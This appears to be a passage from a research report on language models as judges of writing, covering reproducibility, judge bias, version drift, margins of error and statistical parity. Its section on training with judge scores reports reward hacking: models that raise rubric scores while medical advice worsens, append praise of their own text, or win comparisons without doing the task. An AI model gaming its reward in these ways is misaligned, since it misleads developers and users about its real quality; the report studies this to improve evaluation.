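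The ProfBench table can be used to check whether open and closed judges favour different models, though only one of the judged models is open. Compared with the average for the two closed models, DeepSeek-R1 gained most with Claude Sonnet 4, a closed judge (about 3 points), and lost most with gpt-oss-120b at high effort, an open-weight judge (more than 2 points). It lost less than 1 point with GPT-4.1, which is also closed. Whether a judge is open or closed is therefore a poor guide to which kind of model it will favour.

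## Whether the results can be reproduced

A biased judge can produce the same ranking every time, so repeating a test doesn't show that its ranking is right. But a ranking that changes on repetition is weak evidence even of what one judge prefers. Reproducibility involves four separate questions:

- Does the same judge give the same verdict twice?
- Does the verdict survive a reworded prompt or a reformatted text?
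- Does another judge produce the same ranking?
- Can an outsider rerun the test a year later?

### Running the same judge again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. The 29 questions covered areas such as writing, coding and maths, and both answers to each were good. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. This share was about 5% on the median question but over 20% on more than a quarter of the questions.

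Language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Yagubyan's main test used a temperature of 1. At 0, where a model should always take the most probable token, dissent fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining dissent to rounding and to servers processing requests in batches. The main test also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so position bias could explain some of the reversals.

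Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict helps when the judge picks the same story most of the time. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the 50-run majority 87% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. Repetition helps much less when the verdicts are almost evenly split. If a judge picks story A 55% of the time, a developer needs about 270 runs for a 95% chance that the majority verdict is A. Recording only a "win" for A then hides how close the split was, while recording the share of verdicts for each story keeps that information.

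Models judge more consistently when the question is narrower. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to examine 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review incomplete. The model judged whether the agent had admitted this, failed to mention it or claimed to have finished. Over eight repeats, it gave the same answer every time in 91% of cases.

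Rubric marks also vary between runs. When Yagubyan's judges marked the same answer more than once, their marks typically varied by about 0.6 points out of ten, more than the average gap between the two answers being compared. But over a test of 1,000 prompts, errors of that size would move a model's average by only about 0.02 points. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a similar pattern on leaderboards. Rerunning the judge mostly affects individual verdicts and head-to-head results, while the choice of prompts adds more uncertainty than rerunning does about neighbouring positions.

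The largest of these studies is *Reliability without Validity*, in which Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. Besides MT-Bench, they used JudgeBench, where judges pick the correct one of two answers, and RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. They set the temperature to 0 and had 17 of the judges repeat their judgments three to five times on MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

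Retest reliability averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows six of the judges. Position bias is how far, in percentage points, a judge is from choosing each position half the time.

| Judge | Retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
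|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 5.7 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 8.3 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most repeatable judges in the study and had the strongest position bias. A judge that always chose the first text would get a perfect retest score, so a high score is weak evidence of reliability without a test that swaps the order of the texts.

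### Rewording the prompt and reformatting the text

Yagubyan also wrote a second judging prompt with the same meaning and tried both versions on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Twenty cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the result suggests that a leaderboard's ranking depends on the judging prompt as well as the judge.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran a larger test, in which 12 judges marked 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Sunkavalli also checked whether paraphrasing the rubric changed which judges marked more harshly. Of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 judges in this check, the Portuguese paraphrase reversed which judge was harsher in about 3, and the English paraphrase did so in about 12.

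Changing one word in the prompt can change whether a judge is reliable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), every judge passed a basic competence check when the prompt asked which story was better. When it asked which was more creative, every judge with training beyond its base version failed. One of them, a version of the open-weight Zephyr, chose a story's scrambled words over the story itself 87% of the time. Anyone running a leaderboard that scores creativity could run this check on its judge.

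Dev and colleagues built the Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool that automates such tests. A language model rewrites a text in ways that should either leave the mark unchanged or reverse it, and a person can review the rewrites. The researchers tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Besides the student essays already described, they used two safety tests with mostly yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows how often the four judges, on average, gave the expected verdict.

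| Change to the text | Student essays | HarmBench (safety) | FORTRESS (safety) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (repeated copies) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Blank lines | 35% | 62% | 73% |
| Spaces within lines | 53% | 55% | 83% |
| Indentation | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Shorter version | 48% | – | 73% |
| Correct verdict reversed | – | 63% | 50% |

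Dev and colleagues conclude that layout disrupts judges more than paraphrasing does. The essay results don't establish this, because the judges did about as badly on unaltered copies as on respaced ones. The HarmBench results give better support, since the judges scored 68% on unaltered copies and 50% to 62% on respaced ones. On FORTRESS, however, paraphrasing disrupted the judges more than layout did. Each test used only about ten items, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

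The low score for reversed verdicts on FORTRESS is more worrying, because guessing would also give 50%. The harness can also plant violations in long records of an AI agent's work. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 planted violations, and the three other judges caught 14 each.

### Switching to another judge

Yagubyan's two judges chose the same answer on 22 of the 29 questions (kappa 0.51), although both came from OpenAI. Bhat and colleagues found that changing the judge often changed the models' ranking in their test of advertising ideas.

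Judges can also differ greatly in harshness. On the Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's study, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. The judges' correlations with human marks ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, so a developer choosing by correlation wouldn't notice the difference in harshness. Disagreement between judges about which essays were good accounted for 14% of the variation in scores, compared with 8% for differences between repeated marks by the same judge.

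The judge that is most accurate on single comparisons may not be the best at ranking whole systems. Gera, Boni and colleagues argue in *JuStRank* that tests of single comparisons overlook factors that affect these rankings. For example, errors that all favour one model distort a ranking more than scattered errors do.

The most accurate judge also depends on the test. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that a different judge was most accurate on each of three sets of paired answers. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a fall of 15 places, though their abstract gives the largest shift as 14. The rankings shift partly because the judges' scores are close together on MT-Bench, where kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro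 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished in the top four on all three benchmarks.

Norman and colleagues also report that every judge's kappa on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 points below its raw agreement. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 85% and kappa was 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but correcting for chance on pairs without ties would lower 85% only to a kappa of about 0.70. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the kappas seem to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from ties.

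The same study found almost no length bias on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This result is unlikely to carry over to long-form writing, because MT-Bench answers are short and three of the same judges clearly preferred the padded answers in Soumik's test.

None of the three benchmarks tests long-form writing, so the other figures may not carry over either. The warning about repeatable but biased judges still applies to texts of any length, because a judge with a fixed preference for one position gives repeatable verdicts whatever the texts contain. The changes in rank are a good reason to test a judge on the kind of writing it will grade. Judges may also be less stable on long stories of similar quality than on short answers. Swapping the order of the answers reversed about 9% of the median judge's verdicts on MT-Bench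 and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench.

### Rerunning the test a year later

A company can withdraw a closed judge at any time. Claude Sonnet 4, which also judges EQ-Bench Creative Writing, marked all of Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays. Before the English essays were ready to mark, its provider classed it as a legacy model, and the service began rejecting Sunkavalli's requests.

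Switching to a newer version of a model can change the marks. On the 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4 did, and Sonnet 4.6 marked them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. If a school switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its marks would fall sharply even if its students wrote just as well.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three open-weight judges on machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while Gemma 4 may have been slightly stricter than Gemma 3. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though its written comments differed between proposals. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem did not appear when the same model reviewed code.

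Switching to the new version of each judge changed 37% to 59% of the proposals selected as the best 30%, depending on the judge. Rerunning the old version would also have changed some of the selection, but the new version changed 12 percentage points more of it for Qwen, 14 more for Mistral and 35 more for Gemma.

Makers can also update a closed model without changing its name. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of texts with human labels, called anchors, and regularly having the judge mark them again. If the marks change, the judge has changed. Sunkavalli found that 20 anchor essays were enough to reliably detect four of five version changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100.

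Detecting a change doesn't always make it possible to correct old scores. If a new judge marks everything 50 points lower, adding 50 points restores the old scale. If it ranks the texts differently, they must all be marked again. In Zhang and Yang's data for Qwen and Gemma, the best straight-line adjustment explained less than 8% of the variation in individual proposals' score changes.

Smaller changes can also prevent an exact rerun. A developer may edit the judge's prompt, raise the temperature or change how long the judge reasons before answering. An open-weight judge can also give different verdicts depending on which company hosts it, because one company may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, and another may run different software or shorten long inputs.

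A judge sometimes refuses to answer or returns something that the scoring program can't read. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of research ethics, GPT-5.5 returned a usable verdict on 99.5% of 21,600 answers and Claude Opus 4.7 on 95.5%. The program needs a rule for handling unusable verdicts. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, an unreadable first verdict counted as a vote for answer A, and the program didn't record how often this happened. If two models are equally good and one always appears as A, a 4.5% failure rate under this rule would give that model a false lead of about 16 Elo points.

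Leaving out failed verdicts can also distort a ranking. A judge is probably more likely to refuse to evaluate violent or sexual stories, so the remaining results would underrepresent models that write them well.

### Open-weight judges as a remedy

Bavaresco, Hanna and colleagues (2025) name reproducibility as a concern with closed judges. Anyone can archive a copy of an open-weight model, which removes the risk of losing access if its developer withdraws it. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets two people confirm that they have the same version. Zhang and Yang identified their open-weight judges by hash and published all 14,882 judge responses in the study. Fein and colleagues released their trained judges from LitBench.

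An open-weight judge can be as accurate as a closed one. In Dev and colleagues' tests, Llama 4 Maverick had the best average on both safety tests and scored within a point of the best judge on essays. However, the tests were small and did not include long fiction.

Archiving a judge's weights makes its results reproducible only if the software, numerical precision and settings used to run it are also recorded. Archiving also preserves the judge's faults, such as the strong position bias of Qwen 3 8B and the nearly constant scores of Mistral Small 3.2, both open-weight models.

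A frozen judge may also become outdated. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether fine-tuned judges remain useful as the models they grade change. A judge that could separate the best writing models of 2025 may give all their successors top marks. A leaderboard could keep an archived open-weight judge for continuity, run a newer judge beside it, and publish both rankings.

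### Margins of error for prompts and judges

*MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, repeated its judge's marking ten times. The margins were about as wide as the gaps between neighbouring models, so *MÖVE* recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers. Those margins cover only repeated marking by one judge, and different prompts or another judge could move the scores further. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) warn that judged benchmarks can produce rankings that appear certain but are largely noise.

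Resampling measures how much a model's lead depends on which prompts were in the test. For EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a program can draw 32 prompts at random from the test's 32, allowing repeats, so that some prompts are left out. It recalculates model A's lead over model B from the prompts drawn, and repeats this several thousand times. The margin to publish is the range that contains the middle 95% of these leads.

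A model's three answers to each prompt have to stay together in each draw, because they are not independent. If a model is bad at writing comic dialogue, all three of its attempts at a comic scene will probably be weak.

The formula for a panel of correlated judges also works for correlated answers. If results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, a model's 96 pieces give as much information as 48 independent ones, and at 0.8 they give as much as 37. At a correlation of 0.5, a program that treated the pieces as coming from 96 separate prompts would report a margin of 14 Elo points instead of 20. EQ-Bench's *Judgemark*, a related test of judges, correctly says that running the creative-writing test three times narrows its margins, but tripling the number of prompts would narrow them more.

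Repeated verdicts from one judge can add even less information. When Yang and colleagues took several votes from the same Qwen judge on difficult comparisons, the correlation between the votes' errors was 0.94 or higher. The smallest Qwen judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

To include uncertainty about the choice of judge, the program also draws judges at random from a panel in each round. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges creates an error that more prompts can't reduce. Suppose A's lead over B varies by 1.5 points from prompt to prompt and by 0.2 points from judge to judge, both measured as standard deviations. If these are the only sources of error, the margin for P prompts and J judges is:

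1.96 × √(1.5²/P + 0.2²/J)

| Prompts | Judges | Margin on the lead |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3 | ±0.37 |
| 1,000 | 3 | ±0.24 |
| 10,000 | 3 | ±0.23 |
| 1,000 | 10 | ±0.15 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 prompts barely narrows the margin of error, but adding seven judges narrows it by more than a third. Three judges are too few to measure their disagreement well. Judges that share a bias will also disagree too little, so the true uncertainty is larger than the margin of error suggests. A test with one judge can't measure this disagreement at all, and its margin applies only to that judge's ranking.

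### What a reproducible result must publish

- Every prompt and every text that the judge read, including any cuts. Outsiders can then grade the same texts even after the models that wrote them have gone.
- The judge's exact version, host and dates of use, plus the hash, numerical precision and software for an open-weight judge.
- The full judging prompt and rubric, with the temperature and reasoning settings.
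- Every raw verdict with the order of the texts, the number of failures and refusals, and the rule for handling them.
- The scoring code and, because ratings depend on the pool of models, the past results that it uses.
- Margins of error from resampling whole prompts and, where there is a panel, judges.
- The judge's marks on a fixed set of anchor texts, before and after any change of version.

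## Models trained on a judge's scores

Developers use judges' scores to train models as well as to rank them. This training makes a model more likely to produce writing that the judge scores highly, which may be better writing or may only match that judge's biases. If a leaderboard uses a judge with the same biases, the model's rank will rise in either case.

### From score to reward

POLARIS and ACE-RL, two methods for training small models to write at length, use reinforcement learning. The model produces text, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Both use a version called GRPO, which repeats four steps:

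1. The model writes several drafts for one prompt.
2. The judge scores each draft.
3. A program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far apart the scores are.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the word choices in above-average drafts become more likely and those in below-average drafts less likely.

Suppose five drafts score 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40. The average is 50 and the standard deviation is about 7.1. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.4, 0.7, 0, −0.7 and −1.4. If the best draft opened with dialogue and the worst with the weather, the model becomes slightly more likely to open its next story with dialogue. Over thousands of drafts, these small shifts change how the model writes.

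Only score differences within the group affect training. If a judge gives every draft ten extra points, the extra points have no effect because the average also rises by ten. But if it gives three extra points to drafts with elaborate metaphors, the model learns to write such metaphors more often.

### Why the score can rise faster than the quality

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A model can therefore raise its score by writing better or by supplying more of what the judge overrates. Researchers call the second reward hacking.

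The clearest example is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained a small Qwen model on checklists of medical advice. The model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Each checklist item added to the reward separately, so the model could make up for missing the crucial decision by mentioning easier things. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

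A weak judge makes the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where the training judge newly marked a criterion as met. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge on medical questions, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these judgments early in training and 65% by the end. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

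*Writing-Zero* (2025) describes models that learn a shortcut in writing tasks, which is to append praise or justification of their own text. A model trained on a reward model that outputs only a number added about seven times as much of this text as one trained with a different reward model and method. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) suggests why such rewards give poor guidance on style. Standard reward models predicted people's preferences little better than chance on 1,800 pairs of texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length.

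### POLARIS

Rajendhran and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. For training data they bought 100 short-story anthologies and took 1,388 stories of up to 4,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a prompt to fit each story.

The model wrote five drafts per prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash scored them on the researchers' Story Quality rubric. A program divided each score by the maximum of 108 and deducted penalties for repetition, missing the requested length and blank output. Each group also included the human story as a sixth text. The drafts' scores can become more similar as training goes on, which leaves the model little to learn from, and the human story usually scored higher than the drafts. Flash scored about 6,400 drafts during the run, which cost just under $500.

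The researchers then compared the trained model, POLARIS-9B, with 13 others on the 32 prompts of EQ-Bench Creative Writing. They ran this test themselves with Gemini 3 Flash as the pairwise judge, so the ratings aren't comparable with the public leaderboard's. GPT-5.4 also scored the models' answers against a rubric. The table shows the top nine models by pairwise rating.

| Model | Pairwise rating (Gemini 3 Flash) | Rubric mark (GPT-5.4) |
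|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 1911 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1783 | 80.5 |
| POLARIS-9B | 1661 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1627 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1620 | 75.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1514 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1503 | 68.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1460 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (before training) | 1352 | 59.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash, as judge, ranked its own stories fifth, 41 points below those of POLARIS-9B, which came third. Simple self-preference can't explain POLARIS-9B's place, because it would have lowered that model's rank.

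Flash supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so its scoring preferences could still explain part of POLARIS-9B's result. POLARIS-9B was trained on Flash's scores for thousands of drafts, and its stories might fit those preferences better than Flash's own stories do. When GPT-5.4 did the scoring, POLARIS-9B ranked seventh instead of third. Some of that drop may come from the switch to rubric scoring, and the two Gemma models just above POLARIS-9B led it by less than a point.

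### ACE-RL

In *ACE-RL*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) replaced the general quality score with a checklist for each request. They collected 32,000 requests for long texts from real conversations with chatbots. Qwen3-235B, a large model, turned each request into about five questions and set a target length. For a request to plan the disks in a home server, one question was whether the two smallest disks form the boot device, as the user specified. Another was whether the plan allows for future expansion, which the user only hinted at.

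During training, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scores each question 1 if the draft fully meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The average is the checklist score. A program scores length separately, giving 1 to any draft within 20% of the target and gradually less beyond that. The reward is the average of the two scores. For example, a draft that fully meets three of five questions and partly meets the other two has a checklist score of 0.8. If it has only 1,500 of the 3,000 words requested, its length score is still 0.86, and its reward is 0.83.

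With a plain judge reward, the judge scores general qualities such as coherence and relevance. Those scores tend to bunch together, and the researchers found that checklist rewards varied more within each group of drafts. The checklist questions also fit the request, so if a user wants an ending in the style of O. Henry, the checklist can include a question about an ironic twist.

These constraints are easier to check than overall quality, but only length is checked by counting. A language model answers every question on the checklist, and some questions require taste. For example, one question in the checklist for an imagined dictatorship is whether the response offers insight into tensions such as freedom versus security. A lenient judge might accept a paragraph that only names the tension.

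The table shows scores on WritingBench, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 72.43 | 57.04 |
| Plain judge reward | 79.65 | 70.28 |
| ACE-RL | 82.56 | 78.57 |

Of the 10 points the 4-billion-parameter model gained, about 7 came from the plain reward and about 3 from the checklist method. The trained model scored above Claude 3.7 Sonnet (78.48) and below OpenAI's o3 (85.27), both since superseded. It still reached 81.76 when it scored its own drafts during training, so the gain didn't depend on a more capable judge. The gain might reflect either better writing or better coverage of the checklists.

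### Evidence that the gains are real

Rajendhran and colleagues repeated the pairwise test on five models with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, and POLARIS-9B placed second, as it did under Gemini 3 Flash. If it had only learned to write what Flash scores highly, its lead over other models should have mostly disappeared under another company's judge. GPT-5.4's leads serve as a rough control because, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it wasn't trained on Flash's scores.

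| Lead, in Elo points | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| POLARIS-9B over its untrained version | 315 | 242 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 over the same model | 536 | 418 | 78% |
| POLARIS-9B over Gemma 4 31B | 146 | 105 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 over Gemma 4 31B | 367 | 281 | 77% |
| POLARIS-9B over Qwen3.5-27B | 149 | 79 | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 over Qwen3.5-27B | 370 | 255 | 69% |

Sonnet 5 gave both models smaller leads than Flash did. In two of the three comparisons, POLARIS-9B kept nearly as large a share of its lead as GPT-5.4 did. Against Qwen3.5-27B it kept a smaller share, leading by 79 points instead of the 103 it would have had at GPT-5.4's share. The 24-point difference may reflect scoring preferences specific to Flash, but with only 32 prompts it may also be chance.

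The improvement also carried over to longer stories. POLARIS-9B trained on stories of up to 4,000 words. On requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, GPT-5.4 gave it 44.1 on Story Quality, compared with −11.8 for the untrained version and 24.6 for Qwen3.5-27B. A few surface habits probably wouldn't keep a story coherent at that length. However, POLARIS-9B wrote 72% of the requested length, compared with 82% for Qwen3.5-27B, and shorter stories are easier to keep coherent.

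Human readers confirmed part of the gain. Two people with experience of copyediting or freelance writing rated 60 texts, which three models had written in response to 20 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each one. Some prompts asked for non-fiction, such as a wedding speech. POLARIS-9B won 67.5% of comparisons with its untrained version, counting ties as half a win, with a margin of error from 55% to 80%. In the ACE-RL study, people also preferred the trained 4B model to both its untrained version and the version trained on a plain judge reward.

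Reward hacking may also be less severe in writing than in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied the same kind of checklist training to writing, and scores on separate criteria rose by 16 points instead of falling. Two judges from different companies, neither given a rubric, preferred the trained model at least 98% of the time. The researchers don't know why writing improved, and no people read the results.

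### Evidence of learned taste

The same two readers found POLARIS-9B and Qwen3.5-27B about equal, with POLARIS-9B winning 51% of those comparisons (margin of error 41% to 61%). Flash's ratings in the 14-model test put POLARIS-9B 158 points ahead, which implies a 71% win rate. Sonnet 5's ratings put it 79 points ahead, which implies 61%, at the top of the readers' range. The readers often disagreed, which makes any real lead look smaller, and they read a wider mix of texts than the judges did. Even so, their verdicts suggest that both judges overrated POLARIS-9B relative to the larger model.

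Ornate prose is one possible reason. Readers praised POLARIS-9B's voice and ambition but complained of heavy, jargon-filled language and contradictory details. GPT-5.4's marks show a similar pattern. Training raised the model's coherence mark from 7.7 to 11.9 out of 20, but its mark for forced metaphor, where lower is better, fell only from 17.4 to 16.3, compared with 8.4 for GPT-5.4's own stories. The untrained model already had this fault, and training barely reduced it even though the reward included a penalty for overwrought language.

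Training and test overlap more obviously in ACE-RL. The training checklists and WritingBench's criteria are both specific to each request, and both judges are Qwen models. On Arena-Write, the 4B model's win rate rose from 39% to 68%, but the judge was Qwen3-235B, which had written the training checklists. The human comparisons support the gain over the untrained model, but they don't test whether the 4B model writes better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

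Closed models may have the same advantage. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback from people or AI as the predominant way to train models on tasks whose results can't be checked directly. Developers of closed models probably use it for writing too, but they seldom say which judges or rubrics supply the reward. If a company trained a closed model on scores from one of its own models, and a leaderboard used a related judge, outsiders couldn't see the connection. The overlap in POLARIS is visible only because its researchers published the method. Training on scores differs from preference leakage because a model can learn a judge's preferences without training on anything the judge has written.

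### The test that separates them

To tell whether a model trained on a judge's scores writes better or has only learned that judge's preferences, researchers need to test it on new prompts, with judges not used in training and human readers who don't know which model wrote each text. New prompts show whether the improvement extends beyond the training tasks. A judge from another company reveals habits that only the training judge favors, and human readers can reveal preferences that language models share.

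*Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies the first two checks during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts. If the training judge's scores rise while the outside judge's fall, the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't cause this pattern.

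High scores on new prompts from a different judge don't guarantee that a model is doing the tasks. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard without doing them, which anyone who read the answers would have noticed. The prompts were new to the model, and the judge, GPT-4.1, had played no part in its training.

The human study has to be large enough to detect the lead in the judges' scores. Sonnet 5's ratings imply a 61% win rate for POLARIS-9B over Qwen3.5-27B. To have an 80% chance of confirming that lead, researchers would need about 150 independent comparisons without ties. The POLARIS study had 40, from two readers on 20 prompts. Readers would also have to compare the trained model directly with the closed models it is said to match, which they did not do in either the POLARIS or the ACE-RL study.

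## What parity between two groups of models means

People who say that open-weight models write as well as closed ones may have any of five findings in mind:

- An open-weight model ranks next to a closed one on a leaderboard.
- The two models' error bars overlap.
- The difference between them is smaller than a margin that the testers stated in advance.
- The open-weight and closed groups have the same average score.
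- Open-weight models reach the closed models' level after a short delay.

All five are called parity, but only the finding about a stated margin limits how different two models can be. The other four can hold even when readers would clearly prefer one model's writing.

### Adjacent ranks

A rank gives a model's position but not its distance from its neighbours. In the April 2026 ratings from Lech Mazur's short-story test, which cover 23 entries, the closed Mistral Medium came seventh and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 eighth. Their ratings imply that Mistral Medium would win 70% of its comparisons with the rest of the pool and Kimi K2.5 would win 60%. Their ratings' 95% ranges, 1.48 to 1.86 and 0.62 to 1.04, do not overlap. The ratings of the two GLM models in ninth and tenth place differ by only 0.04.

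Ranks also depend on how many versions of a model the testers enter. GPT-5.4, entered at two reasoning settings, holds first and second place. If the testers had entered it only once, Kimi K2.5 would have ranked seventh with the same stories.

### Overlapping error bars

The open-weight GLM-5 has a rating of 0.52 in the same table, with a range of −0.07 to 1.10. That range overlaps with those of Kimi K2.5, which is rated higher, and ByteDance's closed Seed 2.0 Pro, which is rated lower and has a range of −0.50 to 0.07. The overlaps mean only that the test measured GLM-5 too imprecisely to rank it against either model. They don't mean that GLM-5 equals both, because Kimi K2.5 and Seed 2.0 Pro would then equal each other, and their ranges are more than half a point apart.

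Two models' error bars can overlap even when the difference between their scores is too large to attribute to chance. Suppose the scores have independent margins of ±0.2. The margin on the difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, not 0.4, so a lead of 0.3 is statistically clear although the bars overlap. When both models answer the same prompts, the margin on the difference is often even narrower, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. The model-comparison service behind Fronset's *A Three-Way Tie for Best Long-Form Writer. Let Price Decide* (2026) treats any overlap as a tie, but the gaps between its three leaders, at most 0.12 points out of ten, are small enough to count as ties when the difference is tested directly.

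The overlap rule also produces more apparent ties when the test is small, because halving the number of prompts widens every error bar by about 40%.

### A difference within a stated margin

Suppose a judge makes 96 independent comparisons between an open-weight model and a closed one, and the open-weight model wins 46, or 48%. The 95% margin of error on a share p from n comparisons is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52/96) = 0.10

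The open-weight model's true share of wins could therefore be anywhere from about 38% to 58%, which puts it between 85 Elo points behind the closed model and 56 points ahead. Because this range includes an even split, the testers can report no significant difference. They would report the same thing from this sample even if the judge would pick the closed model in 62% of all such comparisons.

In an ordinary significance test, the testers assume that the models are equal and look for evidence against it. In an equivalence test, they assume that the models differ by more than some margin, and they may claim parity only if the data rule that out. They choose the margin before collecting the comparisons. If it is 5 percentage points either side of an even split, the whole range must lie between 45% and 55%. The range of 38% to 58% includes an even split but extends past both limits, so the 96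 comparisons show neither a difference nor parity.

Narrowing the margin of error to 3 points takes 1.96² × 0.25/0.03², or about 1,070 comparisons. That many would prove parity within 3 points only if the observed share were exactly 50%, since any other result would push one end of the range past the limit. A test therefore needs more comparisons to allow for chance variation, and the last column of the table gives the number for an 80% chance of proving parity when the two models really are equal.

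| Margin either side of 50% | Equivalent Elo lead | Comparisons for a margin of error this size | Comparisons for an 80% chance of proving parity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 points | 70 | 96 | 260 |
| 5 points | 35 | 380 | 1,050 |
| 3 points | 21 | 1,070 | 2,920 |
| 2 points | 14 | 2,400 | 6,570 |

Many equivalence tests use a 90% range instead of a 95% one, which would lower the figure of 1,070 to about 750. Errors by the judge have a much larger effect, and they raise the number of comparisons needed. A judge that picks the readers' choice 73% of the time shrinks a 5-point preference among readers to 2.3 points in its verdicts. A test with that judge would need about 5,000 comparisons, not 1,050, to show that readers' preferences are within 5 points of even, and the judge's errors would have to be unbiased.

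Testers can't derive the margin from statistics alone. A publisher of cheap genre fiction might accept a model whose stories lose 55 comparisons out of 100 if it costs much less to run, and a literary magazine might not. The testers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they could always pick one slightly wider than their range.

Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, gave 26 models 50 computer-security tasks in which an agent reads a report on an intrusion and writes a rule to detect it. Scores run from 0 to 1. Under the benchmark's usual limit on messages, the open-weight Kimi K3 led the best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 0.010, with a 95% range from −0.042 to 0.055. Garg and colleagues claim parity between the best open-weight and closed models. This result would support their claim if they had chosen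 a margin of 0.06, but not if they had chosen 0.03. With the message limit relaxed, first and fifth place were 0.05 apart.

That range covers uncertainty about the choice of tasks but not variation between runs. The open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash came first with 0.74 in one run, with the limit relaxed, and scored 0.70 in another, which would have put it third. In the better run, it led Kimi K3 by 0.025, with a range from 0.002 to 0.057. The lead is statistically significant because the range excludes zero, but it still counts as parity under a margin of 0.06 because the whole range falls within that margin.

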